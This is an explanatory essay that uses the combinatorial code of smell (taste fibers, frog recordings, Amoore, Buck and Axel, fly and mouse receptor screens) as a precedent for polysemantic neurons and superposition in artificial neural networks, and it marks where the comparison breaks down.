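# The Combinatorial Code of Smell as a Precedent for Distributed Features in Neural Networks, and Where the Comparison Fails

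## What it means for a receptor or a neuron to stand for something

Humans have about 400 types of odorant receptor, the proteins in the nose that bind odorous molecules, but can smell far more than 400 kinds of molecule. This is possible because a molecule typically activates several receptor types, a receptor type usually responds to several molecules, and the set of active receptors differs from one molecule to the next. Neuroscientists call this arrangement a combinatorial code. *Odor coding in the mammalian olfactory epithelium* (Kurian, Naressi and colleagues, 2021) reviews how it works.

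Artificial neural networks, the trained mathematical systems behind chatbots and image classifiers, seem to have a similar property. A network contains thousands of simple numerical elements called neurons, and a single neuron often responds to several concepts with no evident connection. The introductory site AISafety.info gives the example of a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) begins by noting that it would be very convenient if each neuron corresponded to one clean feature of the input. An analyst could then go through a network neuron by neuron and write down what each one does. Smell gives some reason not to expect this of artificial neurons, since one receptor type does not stand for one smell.

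### From odorant to cortex

An odorant is a single kind of molecule that a nose can detect. An odor is the smell a person or animal perceives, usually from a mixture of odorants. The smell of chocolate, for example, is made up of roughly 600 compounds (Dikeçligil and Gottfried, 2023, *What Does the Human Olfactory System Do*). Inhaled air carries odorants to the olfactory epithelium, a patch of tissue high in the nasal cavity, where they bind to receptors on the fine hairs of sensory neurons. Binding changes the receptor's shape and starts a chain of reactions that ends in an electrical signal.

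In mammals, and in most cases in insects, each sensory neuron generally carries one receptor type, so a recording from one neuron is in effect a recording from one receptor type. Kurian and colleagues note that immature neurons express several receptor genes at low levels, while the vast majority of mature ones express a single gene strongly. The nematode worm *C. elegans* is an exception because it has so few chemical-sensing neurons that each must carry many receptors, as Saad, Ryan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Olfactory combinatorial coding supports risk–reward decision-making in Caenorhabditis elegans*.

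The axons of neurons with the same receptor type then converge on glomeruli, which are small balls of synapses. The mouse has about 2,000 glomeruli, each with input from several thousand sensory neurons, according to Buck's Nobel lecture, *Unraveling the Sense of Smell* (2004). That is about two glomeruli per receptor type. Nobody yet knows how closely the human olfactory bulb, the part of the brain that holds the glomeruli, follows the same plan. The fruit fly has between 50 and 60 glomeruli in its equivalent structure, the antennal lobe.

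In the glomerulus, the sensory axons contact second-order cells, which carry the signal onward. These are mitral and tufted cells in mammals and projection neurons in insects. Each mitral cell takes its main input from one glomerulus, as do the projection neurons that matter most for learning in flies. The channels therefore stay largely separate for two stages, although local neurons that run between glomeruli adjust the strength of the signals.

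After that the channels mix. In mammals the second-order cells send axons to several areas, most densely to the piriform cortex. The bulb is arranged by receptor type, but the piriform cortex has no apparent map of odor quality (*Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain*). In insects the projection neurons run to the lateral horn, which serves innate behavior, and to the mushroom body, which serves learning (Parnas, Manoim and Lin, 2024, *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body*). In the fly, each of the mushroom body's roughly 2,000 principal cells, called Kenyon cells, combines signals from several projection neurons.

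### A network layer as a list of numbers

A layer of an artificial network takes in one list of numbers and computes another. Each neuron multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. In symbols,

$$h = \sigma(Wx + b),$$

where $x$ is the incoming list, $W$ holds the weights, $b$ the constants and $\sigma$ the fixed function. Training sets $W$ and $b$ by many small adjustments that reduce the network's errors. The engineers choose the training procedure, and nobody assigns a neuron its job.

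The result $h$ is the activation vector. If the layer has $d$ neurons, $h$ is a point in a space with $d$ dimensions, one per neuron. Parnas and colleagues describe the fly brain the same way. In their "activity space", each exposure to an odor is a point and each nerve cell supplies one coordinate.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and researchers usually assume that it corresponds to a direction $\phi$ in this space. The projection $\phi^\top h$ then measures how strongly the feature is present, and adding a multiple of $\phi$ to the activation vector $h$ should change the network's behavior accordingly. A single neuron's axis is one of infinitely many such directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) treats the assumption as a hypothesis with known exceptions. For example, some language models represent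 the days of the week around a circle.

In some layers there is still a reason to look at single neurons first. Where the function $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately, the computation treats the neuron axes differently from all other directions, so they form a privileged basis. In a language model's residual stream, where successive layers add their outputs to a running total, no operation singles out the axes, and a researcher has no particular reason to expect one coordinate to mean anything. In smell, the privileged axes come from the anatomy, because each receptor type has its own protein and, for two stages, its own wiring.

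Standing for something involves more than responding to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition in which a feature's activation must both predict the presence of a concept and affect the network's behavior with respect to that concept. It applies both conditions to a polysemantic neuron, which responds to several unrelated concepts. The neuron's activation is large for each concept, and changing that activation alters behavior connected with each. A neuron whose activation only correlated with two concepts, without affecting anything downstream, would not qualify.

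### Three receptors and five odorants

This section uses a small invented example to define the two kinds of code precisely. A unit is anything with measurable activity, such as a receptor type, a nerve cell or an artificial neuron. A response matrix has a row for each unit and a column for each stimulus, and each entry gives the strength of that unit's response to that stimulus.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
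|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receptor 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Receptor 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Receptor 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose exactly one of the five odorants is present, at a standard strength. If receptor 1 reads 1, the candidates are A, B and E; if it reads 0, they are C and D. Receptor 2's reading leaves either C, D and E or A and B. Receptor 3 responds to all five odorants, but its reading still leaves either A, C and E or B and D. No single receptor's reading identifies the odorant, but the three readings together always do, because no two odorants have the same column. This is a combinatorial code, in which each odorant activates several receptors and each receptor responds to several odorants.

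The alternative is a labelled line, a unit whose activity alone means one thing to the part of the system that receives it. Its row in the matrix would have a single nonzero entry, but the row isn't enough to identify a labelled line, because the label also depends on how the rest of the system uses the signal. In the fruit fly, the glomerulus DA2 responds only to geosmin, a chemical that accompanies harmful microbes, and activity in its pathway keeps the fly from laying eggs where geosmin is present. *The unique synaptic circuitry of specialized olfactory glomeruli in Drosophila melanogaster* (Gruber, Cantera and colleagues, 2025) contrasts DA2 with the glomerulus DL5, whose sensory neurons respond to several odorants, including benzaldehyde. Both kinds of channel are in the same antennal lobe, and Saad and colleagues describe smell in general as a hybrid of labelled lines and combinatorial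 coding.

If every odorant activated exactly three of a mouse's roughly 1,000 receptor types, there would be about 166 million possible activation patterns. (Buck gives "almost one billion", which counts each set of three once for every order of its members.) But this count applies only when patterns arrive one at a time, and much of the confusion in comparisons between noses and networks comes from overlooking this limit.

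### Three claims that people run together

Someone who calls a code "distributed" may mean that each unit responds to many things, that there are more things than units, or that nobody can recover the things from the pattern of responses. The matrix shows how some of these can be true while others are false. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that doubling the amount of an odorant doubles every entry in its column, that responses to a mixture add up, and that readings are exact. Real receptors don't fully meet these assumptions.

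Take a world that contains only A, D and E, in any mixture, with unknown amounts $a$, $d$ and $e$. The receptors give

$$r_1 = a + e, \qquad r_2 = d + e, \qquad r_3 = a + 2d + e.$$

Every receptor still responds to at least two odorants, so no reading stands for one odorant alone. Yet subtracting the first equation from the third gives $d = (r_3 - r_1)/2$; then $e = r_2 - d$ and $a = r_1 - e$. There are no more odorants than receptors here, and an observer who knows the matrix can recover all three amounts exactly.

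The same holds in a network if it represents a few features along directions that do not line up with its neurons. Each neuron looks polysemantic, but a suitable change of axes separates the features again. The essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues this at length because researchers and funders often treat the two terms as one. Superposition, the representation of more features than there are dimensions, does force units to respond to more than one feature, because there are too few axes for each feature to have its own, but such responses do not establish superposition. Barez and colleagues likewise argue that observing polysemantic neurons in large language models does not by itself show why they are polysemantic.

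With all five odorants back, there are more odorants than receptors, but an observer can still identify each one at any strength if they arrive one at a time. When receptor 2 is silent, the odorant is A or B, and the ratio of receptor 3's response to receptor 1's is 1 for A and 2 for B. The same reasoning separates C from D when receptor 1 is silent. If all three receptors respond equally, the odorant is E.

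Having fewer units than odorants becomes a problem when odorants are mixed. A and D together give the readings 1, 1 and 3, and so do B and C together, so the two mixtures cannot be told apart from the three numbers. In general, three equations cannot fix five unknown amounts. Whether the shortage of units matters therefore depends on how many of the possible odorants are present at once. The condition in which only a few are present is called sparsity. Information can also be lost without a shortage of units. If two odorants had identical columns, a nose would still confuse them even if it had a hundred spare receptor types that responded to neither.

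Whether information can be recovered also depends on what kind of cell reads the pattern. Suppose a later cell can only add up its inputs with fixed weights and fire when the total reaches a threshold. With one odorant present at standard strength, a cell that adds receptors 1 and 3 and fires at a total of 3 responds to B alone, and other weights pick out each of the other four. But no such cell can fire for both A and D while staying silent for both B and C, even though the pattern contains the information needed to separate them. Whatever the weights, the totals for A and D add up to the same figure as the totals for B and C, so if A and D both reach the threshold, at least one of B and C must too. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) shows the same difficulty in a code where four on-off neurons distinguish every colored shape in a set, but a weighted sum generally cannot pick out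 a single color or a single shape.

Even the plainest of the three claims, that a unit responds to many things, depends on a prior list of things. The columns of a response matrix are somebody's choice. Suppose a network has to multiply two numbers, $x$ and $y$. One natural method uses the identity

$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2}{4} - \frac{(x-y)^2}{4},$$

with some neurons working on the sum and others on the difference. To an observer who varies $x$ and $y$ one at a time, a neuron that tracks $x+y$ seems to respond to two unrelated quantities. To an observer who thinks in sums and differences it responds to one. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* offers this as a case of apparent polysemanticity with only two quantities in play and no superposition at all. A receptor invites the same question. Five odorants that look unrelated in a chemist's catalogue may share the one bit of molecular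 shape that fits the protein, and then the receptor is broadly tuned over odorants and narrowly tuned over shapes.

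## From 1941 to 1990: broadly tuned sense cells and the first distributed networks

Physiologists proposed a pattern code for the chemical senses about half a century before anyone found the genes for odorant receptors. They first reached the idea by studying taste, where the list of basic qualities seemed settled. Psychologists in the 1930s recognized four: sweet, sour, salty and bitter. Carl Pfaffmann, an American psychologist doing his doctorate in Lord Adrian's laboratory at Cambridge, looked for the nerve fibers that carried each one.

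### Taste fibers and the across-fiber pattern

Pfaffmann dissected a nerve from the cat's tongue until single fibers could be recorded, then applied acid, salt, quinine (which is bitter) and sugar. Riggs, in *Carl Pfaffmann*, recounts the result, which Pfaffmann published in 1941. Every taste fiber responded to acid. Some responded to acid alone, some to acid and salt, and some to acid and quinine. None responded to sugar, and later work showed that cats lack a sweet-sensitive system. Leaving sugar out, the response matrix looks like this:

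| | Acid | Salt | Quinine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acid-only fibers | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Acid-salt fibers | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Acid-quinine fibers | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When an acid-salt fiber fires, the cat may be tasting acid or salt. The acid-only fibers distinguish the two, because they fire for acid but not for salt. Pfaffmann concluded that the brain identifies a taste from the pattern of activity across fibers. The acid-only fibers fit this conclusion less well, because among these stimuli their activity alone is enough to identify acid. The evidence for a pattern code comes from the other two kinds of fiber.

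After the war, Pfaffmann's group at Brown University recorded from taste fibers in rats. A fiber fired faster as the concentration of the solution rose, and although each fiber responded most strongly to one substance, it often responded to others too. The same firing rate could therefore come from a weak dose of the fiber's best stimulus or a strong dose of its second best. Lloyd Beidler and others found that individual sensory cells also responded to several substances, so the fibers' broad sensitivity was not due only to several narrowly tuned cells sharing a fiber. Pfaffmann called the resulting theory the "across-fiber patterning" hypothesis.

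Robert Erickson, a student of Pfaffmann's, made the idea quantitative in the early 1960s. He treated the responses of many fibers to one substance as a profile and measured how similar the profiles of two substances were. In rats, potassium chloride and ammonium chloride gave similar profiles, while sodium chloride gave a different one. Rats trained to avoid one of the similar pair also tended to avoid the other, so the profiles predicted which tastes the animals would confuse.

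Pfaffmann later partly returned to the labelled-line view. Marion Frank, another of his students, recorded from monkeys and found that each taste neuron typically responded most strongly to one stimulus. Riggs reports that Pfaffmann took the neurons' best stimuli as a "clue to their labeled-line significance". Broad tuning is compatible with both theories, so recordings from the fibers alone cannot show which is right. If a neuron responds best to sugar and weakly to salt, the labelled-line view holds that it signals sweetness and that the brain can disregard the weak response, while the pattern view treats that response as part of the message.

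### Recordings from the frog's nose

Smell had no agreed list of basic qualities. By the 1950s, Buck notes, Adrian had found that different mitral cells in the rabbit's olfactory bulb respond to different sets of odorants. But mitral cells receive their signals from the sensory neurons in the nose, and those were harder to record from because the usual glass electrodes killed them.

Robert Gesteland took up the problem as a graduate student in Warren McCulloch's laboratory at MIT, with Jerome Lettvin and Walter Pitts. McCulloch and Pitts had published a founding paper of artificial neuron theory in 1943, a mathematical account of networks built from on-off units. In *The Olfactory Adventure*, Gesteland attributes Pitts's interest to curiosity about molecular kinetics and to the fact that in smell the chemical stimulus acts directly on the receptor membrane. His account does not suggest that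 anyone in the group treated the frog's nose as a model for artificial networks.

The group adapted electrodes that had worked on the thin fibers of the frog's optic nerve, and first recorded from a single cell in 1959. The cells fired irregularly, less than once a second, when no odor was present. An odor usually raised the rate and sometimes suppressed it. The researchers tried to sort the cells into classes by the odors that excited them, but failed. No two cells responded to the whole set of odors in the same way. A given cell's responses were repeatable, but the researchers could not use them to predict another cell's responses, and chemically similar substances often produced very different activity. Even when they knew how a cell responded to each of two odors, they could not predict its response to the mixture.

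Lettvin described the coding of smell as "holistic" in *Neurophysiology*, a progress report from the MIT group written while its 1965 papers on the frog awaited publication. He wrote that every fiber in the olfactory nerve has a broad range of sensitivity.

Gesteland later decided that the search for classes had been certain to fail because the frog recordings mixed young and mature neurons, which nobody suspected at the time. Olfactory sensory neurons live only six or seven weeks, and new ones continually replace them. A young neuron responds to all the test substances as soon as it has grown the fine hairs on which odorants act. About two weeks later its axon reaches the bulb, and from then on it responds to only a fraction of the substances. Some of the breadth in the recordings therefore came from cells that were not yet sending signals to the brain. High concentrations also misled the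 group. A mature neuron fires once and then falls silent when the concentration is well above the level it responds to best, so much of what the group had called inhibition was extreme excitation.

These corrections undermine Lettvin's "every" more than they do pattern coding. Revial, Duchamp and Holley (1978), in *Odour discrimination by frog olfactory receptors*, tested 76 frog cells with 20 pure chemicals at known concentrations. Of the 1,520 trials, 317 excited the cell and 33 inhibited it. Sixteen cells never responded. The other 60 responded on average to about six of the 20 chemicals, which is too many for a cell to identify a chemical by itself but far fewer than all of them.

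### Amoore's primary odors

The chemist John Amoore thought that smell might have basic qualities, much as color vision relies on three kinds of cone. *Odors as cognitive constructs*, a 2025 review, traces the idea to Linus Pauling's remark in 1946 that a molecule shaped like camphor will smell like camphor even if the two are chemically unrelated. Amoore compared the size and shape of hundreds of odorants with the names people most often gave to their smells. He then proposed seven classes: ethereal, camphoraceous, musky, floral, minty, pungent and putrid. For the first five, a molecule's size and shape would determine whether it fitted a receptor site. The last two would depend on its electronic properties.

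Amoore later argued from specific anosmia, in which a person with an otherwise normal sense of smell cannot smell one substance or a small group of related ones. Color blindness had helped show how many kinds of cone there are, and Amoore hoped specific anosmia would do the same for odorant receptors. Amoore measured the lowest concentration at which affected and unaffected people could detect each of a series of related compounds, and took the compound with the largest gap between the groups as the best example of a primary odor. One such compound was isovaleric acid, which smells of sweat.

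This evidence had an advantage over single-cell recordings because it connected the apparent loss of a component with a change in what a person could smell. However, it did not prove a labelled line. Suppose five receptor types respond to an odorant and one is far more sensitive than the rest. A person without that type would need a much higher concentration to notice the odorant, even though the normal code for it is combinatorial. Amoore's own proposal allowed for this, since, as Buck describes it, the receptor proteins varied in their affinity for different odorants.

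The link between molecular shape and smell was also weak in single cells. In *Unitary Responses in Frog Olfactory Epithelium to Sterically Related Molecules*, Getchell (1974) applied six compounds of related shape to frog neurons at low concentrations. Some neurons did not distinguish among them, while others clearly distinguished compounds that evoke similar odors. One cell's thresholds for different compounds could differ by a factor of up to 100,000. If each class of shapes had a single kind of receptor, the cells should have been more consistent in which molecules they responded to alike. The number of receptor kinds remained an open question until the discovery of the receptor genes in 1991.

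### Grandmother cells and Barlow's neuron doctrine

Lettvin, who had called the code of smell holistic, also gave the opposite idea its best-known name, the grandmother cell. In a course at MIT around 1969, he told a story about a fictional neurosurgeon who removed every cell in a patient's brain that stood for the patient's mother, and went on to study grandmother cells. The phrase came to mean a neuron whose activity stands for one particular person or thing.

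In 1972, the vision physiologist Horace Barlow made a serious case that single cells carry meaning. He proposed that fewer cells are active at each later stage of a sensory system, and that each active cell stands for something more specific. At the highest stages, a cell would stand for an event about as complex as the meaning of a word. A small group of active cells would together describe a scene, roughly as the words of a sentence do, so the brain would not need a separate neuron for every scene. Barlow's code therefore used patterns of activity, as Pfaffmann's hypothesis did, but each cell in it also had a meaning of its own.

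Such a code is easy for later cells to use. If one neuron stands for a grandmother, the brain can link her name to her by strengthening that neuron's connections. But every new person or thing needs a cell with suitable connections, and losing a cell may erase what it stood for. By the time Feldman (1986) reviewed the subject in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, the traditional proposals had settled into two extremes: one neuron for each concept, and a fully distributed, "holographic" alternative.

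### Why coarse units can locate things finely

The most careful case for distributed representation came from artificial network research, in a 1986 chapter by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart called *Distributed Representations*, a title that Olah's 2023 essay shares. What they call a distributed representation is in effect a combinatorial code. The chapter's examples are dots, edges and words, not smell or taste, and it supports its claims with arithmetic and simulations.

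The central result concerns how precisely $n$ on-off units can represent the position of a single dot on a surface. One scheme, a local code, divides the surface into $n$ small squares and gives each square its own unit. With 1,000 units, the grid is about 32 by 32, so a dot that crosses the surface from side to side passes through about 32 distinguishable positions.

The other scheme, coarse coding, gives each unit a larger circular zone, or receptive field, and lets the zones overlap. A unit is on whenever the dot is inside its zone. Each time the dot crosses the edge of a zone, one unit switches on or off, so the overall pattern changes. Hinton and colleagues define accuracy as the number of different patterns that arise as the dot moves a standard distance, so we can measure it by counting the edges the dot crosses.

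Let the surface be a square with sides of length 1, and let the $n$ zones have radius $r$ and centers scattered evenly at random. A dot that moves straight across enters every zone whose center lies within $r$ of its path. These centers lie in a strip of width $2r$ and length 1, so there are about $2nr$ of them. The dot crosses the edge of each zone twice, so the accuracy is about $4nr$, ignoring effects at the borders of the square. With 1,000 units, $r = 0.05$ gives 200 distinguishable positions and $r = 0.1$ gives 400, so the whole pattern locates the dot more precisely when each unit is less specific.

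In a space with $k$ dimensions, the strip becomes a cylinder around the path. Its length is fixed and its cross-section has $k-1$ dimensions, so its volume grows as $r^{k-1}$, and the accuracy $a$ follows the same rule:

$$a \propto n\,r^{k-1}.$$

For a feature with six dimensions, such as a short edge in three-dimensional space with its position, orientation and end point, doubling the radius multiplies the accuracy by $2^5$, or 32. On a line, where $k = 1$, accuracy doesn't depend on the radius, so broad tuning doesn't improve it. The accuracy of a local code grows only as the $k$th root of the number of units.

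The gain comes from using each unit more often. A unit that is on with probability $p$ conveys on average

$$-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information, which reaches its maximum of one bit when the unit is on half the time. In the grid of 1,000 squares, each unit is on for one position in a thousand and conveys about 0.01 bits. A unit with a zone of radius 0.1 is on for about 3 percent of positions and conveys about 0.2 bits.

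All this assumes one dot at a time. If 100 dots are scattered at random over the same square, a zone of radius 0.1 contains about three of them on average, and about 96 percent of the units are on. Almost any other arrangement of 100 dots would produce nearly the same pattern. In the grid of small squares, only about a tenth of the units would be on, and they would still show roughly where the dots were. Coarse coding therefore locates an isolated item more accurately but loses the ability to separate items that lie close together. As a rule of thumb, Hinton and colleagues suggest making the zones about as wide as the typical distance between items present at once.

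They give another limit, on what the network can do with the pattern. Neighboring dots activate nearly the same units, so if each active unit simply adds its own effect on the next stage, neighbors will have nearly the same consequences. This helps when similar things call for similar responses but causes trouble when they need very different ones, as two similar odorants would if one came from food and the other from poison.

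Odorants do not come with agreed positions on a surface, so the chapter's version for separate items is closer to the case of smell. Here a unit responds to a set of items, and the network identifies an item as the one that all the active sets have in common. The chapter works this out for words and their meanings, treating a meaning as a collection of small elements. Each word activates $u$ units, and each of those units also responds to $w-1$ other words. An active unit supports every element that occurs in the meaning of any of its words, and the network accepts an element only if all the active units support it. If a fraction $p$ of all words have a certain element in their meaning, the probability that the network wrongly accepts that element is

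$$f = \left[1-(1-p)^{\,w-1}\right]^{u}.$$

With five active units and ten words per unit, an element that occurs in one word in five is wrongly let through 49 percent of the time. The rate falls to about 9 percent for an element that occurs in one word in ten, and to about five in a million for one that occurs in one word in a hundred. The units can therefore be quite unspecific as long as the elements being distinguished are rare.

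In a simulation of such a code, a network learned to link 20 invented words with random meanings through 20 intermediate units, each of which helped represent many words. After long training it produced the right meaning 99.9 percent of the time. Removing one intermediate unit typically raised the error rate a little for several words, and no word was lost altogether. With a unit missing, the network made 140 errors in 10,000 tests, and in 83 of these it produced the exact meaning of a different word. By contrast, if a missing receptor does explain the specific anosmias Amoore described, the damage falls mainly on one substance or a few close relatives, as it would in a code where some units matter far more than others for particular items.

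### Churchland's vectors and Freeman's rabbits

In the later 1980s, the philosopher Paul Churchland used taste as an example of vector coding, in which a list of activity levels represents something. With four types of taste receptor, each taste is a point in a four-dimensional space, and similar tastes lie close together. In his account, smell works the same way but with more axes. Even six axes with ten distinguishable levels each would give a million positions. Churchland wanted to show that sensations people find impossible to describe in words may have a structure that neuroscience can describe in numbers.

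Churchland's scheme has the same form as Pfaffmann's across-fiber pattern, written as coordinates. This form limits what the scheme can establish about single units, because a set of labelled lines is also a vector, one in which each coordinate has its own meaning. The brain could therefore use vectors whether later cells need all the coordinates or can rely on just one.

The most direct attempt to connect smell with the new networks came from physiology. Skarda and Freeman (1987), in *How brains make chaos in order to make sense of the world*, reported on rabbits with 64 electrodes on the surface of the left olfactory bulb. The thirsty animals learned that water followed one odorant and not another, and licked in response to the first but only sniffed at the second. During each sniff, all 64 electrodes picked up an oscillation with the same waveform, but the pattern of its strength across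 the electrodes varied with the odorant. This pattern identified the odorant far better than chance in the four rabbits that learned to tell the two apart, but failed to do so in the fifth, which did not learn.

No subset of electrodes held the information. The patterns also depended on learning. When the experimenters introduced a new rewarded odorant or changed what an old one predicted, the whole set of patterns appeared to shift, though only slightly compared with the ordinary variation between sessions. Skarda and Freeman inferred that every neuron in the bulb takes part in every discrimination. They argued that their model shared its computational principles with the connectionist networks of the time, in which simple units learn by changing their connections, and they contrasted both with the view of the brain as a digital computer.

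They also proposed mechanisms that those networks lacked, above all chaos, activity that looks random but follows fixed rules. In their model the resting bulb is chaotic. When the animal inhales an odorant it has learned, the bulb shifts into a regular oscillation particular to that odorant. An unfamiliar odorant leaves the bulb in disorder, from which a new pattern can form. Freeman, in *The Physiology of Perception*, proposed that chaos is the property that makes perception possible. In *Chaos, symbols, and connectionism*, a commentary published alongside the rabbit paper, Barnden (1987) doubted that the findings seriously threatened the digital-computer view.

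The recordings do not establish the claim about every neuron, because each electrode averaged the activity of many cells. Most of these were inhibitory cells deep in the bulb, so the electrodes measured the mitral cells, which carry the signal onward, only indirectly. Individual cells could behave very differently even when the averaged activity shows a shared rhythm.

The rabbit results also suggest a different sense of "distributed" from the one in the coarse-coding argument. Skarda and Freeman supposed that the bulb spreads its information so evenly during a sniff that perhaps any fifth of its output would convey the whole message. In a coarse code, each unit contributes a different constraint, so removing four-fifths of the units would eliminate most of the accuracy. Pfaffmann's fibers fit the coarse-coding sense, because the acid-only fibers supplied information that no number of acid-salt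 fibers could replace.

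## Since 1991: which receptors respond to which molecules

Amoore's seven primary odors suggested that the nose might have only a few kinds of receptors. Linda Buck and Richard Axel reported in 1991 that the rat has more than a hundred receptor genes, and researchers later estimated that the mouse has about a thousand.

Buck and Axel started from three guesses, which Buck describes in her Nobel lecture. The first was that the receptor genes would be active only in the olfactory epithelium. The second was that they would form a family of related but varied genes, because odorants vary. The third was that the proteins would resemble G protein-coupled receptors, which pass signals to G proteins inside the cell, because other laboratories had found signs that odorants trigger such a pathway. By 1989 biologists knew the structures of about 20 receptors in this class, which shared a few short stretches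 of sequence.

Buck and Axel used the shared stretches to copy related sequences out of rat nasal tissue, which gave them 64 DNA products. They then cut each product with an enzyme. If a product consists of copies of one gene, the lengths of its fragments add up to the length of the original, as they did for most products. Product 13 broke into many fragments, which suggested a mixture of different genes. The five sequences they read from it were new and related, but no two were the same. They examined ten receptors more fully and found that the amino acids differed widely, as one would expect of proteins that bind molecules of many shapes.

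To learn how the receptors represent smells, researchers had to match individual receptors with the molecules that activate them. The size of the family was not enough to answer the question, because a thousand receptor types could be a thousand labelled lines, each for one odorant.

### Fourteen neurons and their receptors

Bettina Malnic, in Buck's laboratory, did this in 1999 with Takaaki Sato and Junzo Hirono. They loaded single mouse sensory neurons with a dye whose fluorescence changes when calcium enters the cell, as it does when the neuron responds. Then they applied one odorant after another. If a neuron responded, they tested it again with the same odorant at a lower concentration. Finally they isolated the neuron and identified the receptor gene it expressed. They found one receptor gene in each neuron.

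The odorants were simple chain molecules from four chemical families, including acids and alcohols. Their chains had four to nine carbon atoms, and neighbors within a family differed by one carbon. The response matrix covered 14 neurons. Each receptor recognized several odorants, several receptors could detect each odorant, and different odorants activated different combinations of receptors.

The combinations also matched differences in how the molecules smell to people. The acids in the panel smell rancid, sour or sweaty, while the alcohols smell herbal, woody or of oranges. An acid and an alcohol with the same chain differ only in the group of atoms at one end, but in every such pair the two molecules activated different combinations of receptors.

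Malnic's table is good evidence that a combinatorial code exists in the mouse's nose, but weaker evidence of how common broad tuning is. The table included the 14 neurons because they had responded to at least one odorant in the panel, so a neuron that responds only to an unrelated molecule could not have appeared in it. The odorants in the panel were also close chemical relatives. A receptor that binds an acid with eight carbons may well bind the one with seven, and would then count as responding to two odorants even if it binds only a narrow range of shapes.

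### Larger response matrices

In the fruit fly, Elissa Hallem and John Carlson (2006) built a much larger matrix, with 24 receptors from the antenna and 110 odorants. They used a mutant fly in which one kind of sensory neuron lacks its own receptor. They added one receptor at a time to this neuron and recorded its electrical activity, which let them compare all 24 in the same kind of cell. The receptors lay along a continuum rather than in two groups of specialists and generalists, with some responding strongly to very few odorants and others to many. Each broadly tuned receptor was most sensitive to odorants that were similar to one another in structure. Many odorants also pushed a neuron's firing below its resting rate, which a matrix of ones and zeros cannot record.

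Mammals are harder to study this way because their odorant receptors often fail to reach the surface of cultured cells. Harumi Saito and colleagues (2009) put 464 mouse and human receptors into such cells and tested them with 93 odorants. They found at least one activating odorant for 52 mouse receptors and 10 human ones. The other 402 may have needed odorants that were not in the panel, or may not have worked in the cells at all, so a blank row in the matrix could mean either.

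Kiyomitsu Nara and colleagues, also in Buck's laboratory, avoided the problem in 2011 by going back to natural neurons. They tested about 3,000 mouse neurons with 125 odorants of varied structure and smell. Most of the receptors were narrowly tuned, responding to a subset of odorants with related structures, but some were broadly tuned. Nearly every odorant activated a unique set of receptors, usually two or more. The code therefore still looked combinatorial when tested with varied odorants, but the typical receptor was more selective than the phrase "each receptor responds to many odorants" suggests.

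*Extra-nasal odorant receptors*, a 2026 review, estimates that more than 75 percent of working human receptors still have no confirmed odorant. The technology for testing them has improved quickly, however. According to Premium Beauty News, the Japanese company Kao announced in September 2025 that it could express nearly all of the roughly 400 human receptors on cultured cells, after replacing the amino acids that kept them from the surface. Another approach is to predict which odorants activate which receptors. Lu, Vihani and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Smell from Receptor Structure*, trained a deep learning system on predicted receptor structures and measurements of which sensory neurons odorants activate in living animals.

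### Why tuning widens as concentration rises

The number of odorants that activate a receptor depends on the dose. *Olfactory Receptor Responses to Pure Odorants in Drosophila melanogaster* describes recordings from the fly receptor Or13a during exposure to 66 odorants at several dilutions. At one part in a million, two odorants produced a significant response, one of them 1-octen-3-ol. Nine did at one part in ten thousand, and 25 did at one part in a hundred. The same receptor could be called a specialist or a generalist depending on the dilution.

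The reason lies in how molecules bind. In the simplest model, a receptor's response to an odorant at concentration $c$ is

$$R = R_{\max}\,\frac{c}{c+K},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest response that the odorant can produce and $K$ is the concentration that produces half of it. A low $K$ means that the odorant works at low doses. An odorant with a high $K$ is not excluded by the receptor; it needs a larger dose to have the same effect.

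Hopf, Haag and colleagues (2026), in *Receptor Allosterism Governs the Coding of Configurational Walnut Aroma*, measured this half-maximal concentration for the human receptor OR2J2 and 47 odorants that activate it. The most potent was a molecule found in walnuts, (2E,4E,6Z)-nona-2,4,6-trienal, called the trienal below. Its half-maximal concentration was 1.06 micromoles per liter. The next best was a close relative at 8.94, and the weakest needed more than 4,000. Counting the entries in their list gives the following:

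| Concentration (micromoles per liter) | Odorants that reach at least half their maximum |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 3 |
| 30 | 12 |
| 100 | 31 |
| 1,000 | 43 |

High doses also reduce the differences between the receptor's responses to odorants that already activate it. Assuming the two most potent odorants have the same maximum response, the formula predicts that at 1 micromole per liter the trienal produces about 49 percent of that maximum and its relative about 10 percent. At 100 micromoles per liter, they produce about 99 and 92 percent.

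The same effect appears in the columns of the matrix, because an odorant passes the threshold of more receptor types as its concentration rises. Malnic and her colleagues saw this every time they raised a concentration, and Kurian and colleagues conclude that each concentration of an odorant has its own receptor code. This may be why some odorants smell different at higher concentrations, but it also means that the brain needs a way to recognize an odorant even though its code changes with concentration.

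Laboratory screens tend to use high concentrations because the cells respond weakly and experimenters don't want to miss a response. Hopf and colleagues screened their receptors with the trienal at 100 micromoles per liter. The concentration that gives a walnut smell in food is about 10 micrograms per kilogram, or roughly 0.07 micromoles per liter. At that level they detected no response from any receptor, probably because the assay was not sensitive enough. A screen at a thousand times the natural dose can make a receptor seem to respond to more molecules than it does in ordinary smelling, where only the few odorants it responds to best may matter.

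### Labelled lines in the fly

Some receptors respond to only a few molecules even when tested with many. To show that such a receptor is also a labelled line, an experimenter has to test how the rest of the animal uses its signal, and fruit fly genetics makes this possible.

Marcus Stensmyr and colleagues (2012) traced the pathway for geosmin, the microbial odorant to which the glomerulus DA2 is dedicated. The pathway begins with a single class of sensory neurons, which carry the receptor Or56a. The projection neurons they contact also respond only to geosmin. Activating the pathway was enough to make flies avoid an odor source, and the avoidance depended on the pathway. Its signal overrode smells that normally attract flies.

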